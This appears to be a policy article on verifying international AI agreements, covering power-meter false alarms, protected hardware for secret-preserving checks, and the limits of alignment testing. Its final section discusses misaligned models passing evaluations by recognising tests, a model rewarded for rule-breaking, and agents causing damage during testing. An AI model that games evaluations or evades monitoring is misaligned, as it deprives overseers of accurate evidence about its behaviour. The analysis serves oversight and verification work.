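The field is still small. *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop on verifying AI agreements that about 40 people attended. But demand is growing. The think tank IFP reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to prepare to pace automated AI research through international coordination. IFP wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

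If inspectors cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, they can make the owner switch it off. The MIRI draft requires this, and an idle data centre is far easier to check than a busy one. But a shutdown would be very expensive for a legitimate company, so better ways to check running chips would make an agreement easier to accept.

### False alarms

Suppose inspectors monitor 1,000 data centres, and five of them are secretly training a banned model. A meter that catches 96 per cent of violators and wrongly flags 1 per cent of compliant data centres would flag about five violators and ten innocent data centres. About two out of three alarms would be false, even though the meter would classify about 99 per cent of the data centres correctly.

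That result is for a single five-minute reading. A day has 288 readings, so each compliant data centre would trigger about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues combined each day's readings, which lowered the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent per data centre per day. Inspectors would then get about one false alarm a day from all 1,000 data centres. After 100 days, they would still have had about 100 false alarms, with only five violators to find.

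Monitoring individual chips would be worse. Kimpson's test produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 29,000 chips would produce about 3,300 false alarms an hour. A single alarm is too few to estimate the rate well, but there would clearly be too many to investigate each one. Inspectors could respond only when thousands of chips raised an alarm together, as they would during a large training run. But a routine software update might also affect thousands of chips at once.

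An alarm should therefore lead to a second check that needs few resources, such as recomputing a sample of records, before anyone makes an accusation. This works best if the two checks fail for different reasons. The same unusual scientific program might look like training on two power meters, but recomputation would show what the program was. Inspectors can miss some violations as long as they catch enough to make cheating not worth the risk, but a government that keeps facing false accusations may leave the agreement.

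### Secrets

Chatham House expects China to object to outside access. Checks that detect more violations while revealing less about the systems being checked could ease those objections. For example, a power meter reveals little about how a model works, and a hash reveals almost nothing about the data it was computed from.

Harack describes a further method, in which both sides inspect a piece of testing software, run it on private data inside protected hardware, and see only the result. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated this with data that each side wanted to keep from the other. An inspector may also have secrets, since a test for knowledge of biological weapons, for example, can itself contain dangerous information.

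Harack thinks that existing protected hardware is probably good enough for commercial models, but not for state secrets that the United States or China might try hard to steal. For those, Harack suggests a neutral data centre that both sides guard. The two governments would still have to agree on its location, staff and equipment. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends further research and testing to identify arrangements both countries could accept.

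Showing inspectors only "pass" or "fail" protects secrets, but it also keeps them from seeing suspicious activity that the test was not designed to find and that a person reading the logs might notice. A reasonable compromise would be to use the least intrusive checks routinely and allow a few vetted people to see more after an unexplained result. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could leak sensitive information and concentrate power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, such as disabling chips remotely.

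### Whether a model is aligned

All these methods check what people do with computers, but they cannot establish whether the resulting model is aligned. Inspectors mostly have to judge that by testing the model's behaviour, and a misaligned model may behave well because it recognises the test.

Suppose that one model in ten is misaligned and that aligned models always pass the test. If misaligned models fail nine times in ten, a pass lowers the chance that a model is misaligned from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. But if they recognise the test and pass nine times in ten, a pass lowers that chance only to about 9 per cent. Inspectors could not tell from passes alone which case they were in.

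Tests also cover only the failures someone has thought of. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer limits on computing power partly for this reason. A model's answers cannot change the reading on a power meter. A limit restricts how capable a misaligned model might be, but it does not show whether a model is misaligned, since a small model could be misaligned and a large one safe.

Deeper access could make tests more informative. Harack notes that outside evaluators can usually only question a model, without seeing its training data or weights. With access to training records, they might find that a developer had rewarded a model for breaking rules, as OpenAI found it had done when it reviewed its own records after the Hugging Face breach. This evidence does not depend on how the model behaves during a test, though it may not show what the model learned.

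Harack is more optimistic and suggests that developers could use protected hardware to prove that their models will not lie to regulators in their written reasoning. The hardware could prove which test ran on which model and what the result was, but not that the test measures honesty. Baker and colleagues likewise caution that a government can comply with a technical rule that does not achieve its purpose.

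The Hugging Face breach would have been hard to prevent with a limit on computing power, because the agents did the damage while OpenAI was testing a model it had already trained. A network tap could have kept a record of the agents' traffic that they could not alter, but someone would still have had to read it and stop the test. Amodo suggests a further check, proof that the model a company uses for its own AI research has passed agreed tests. This would stop a company from testing one model and secretly using another, but inspectors would still have to judge whether the tests were any good.
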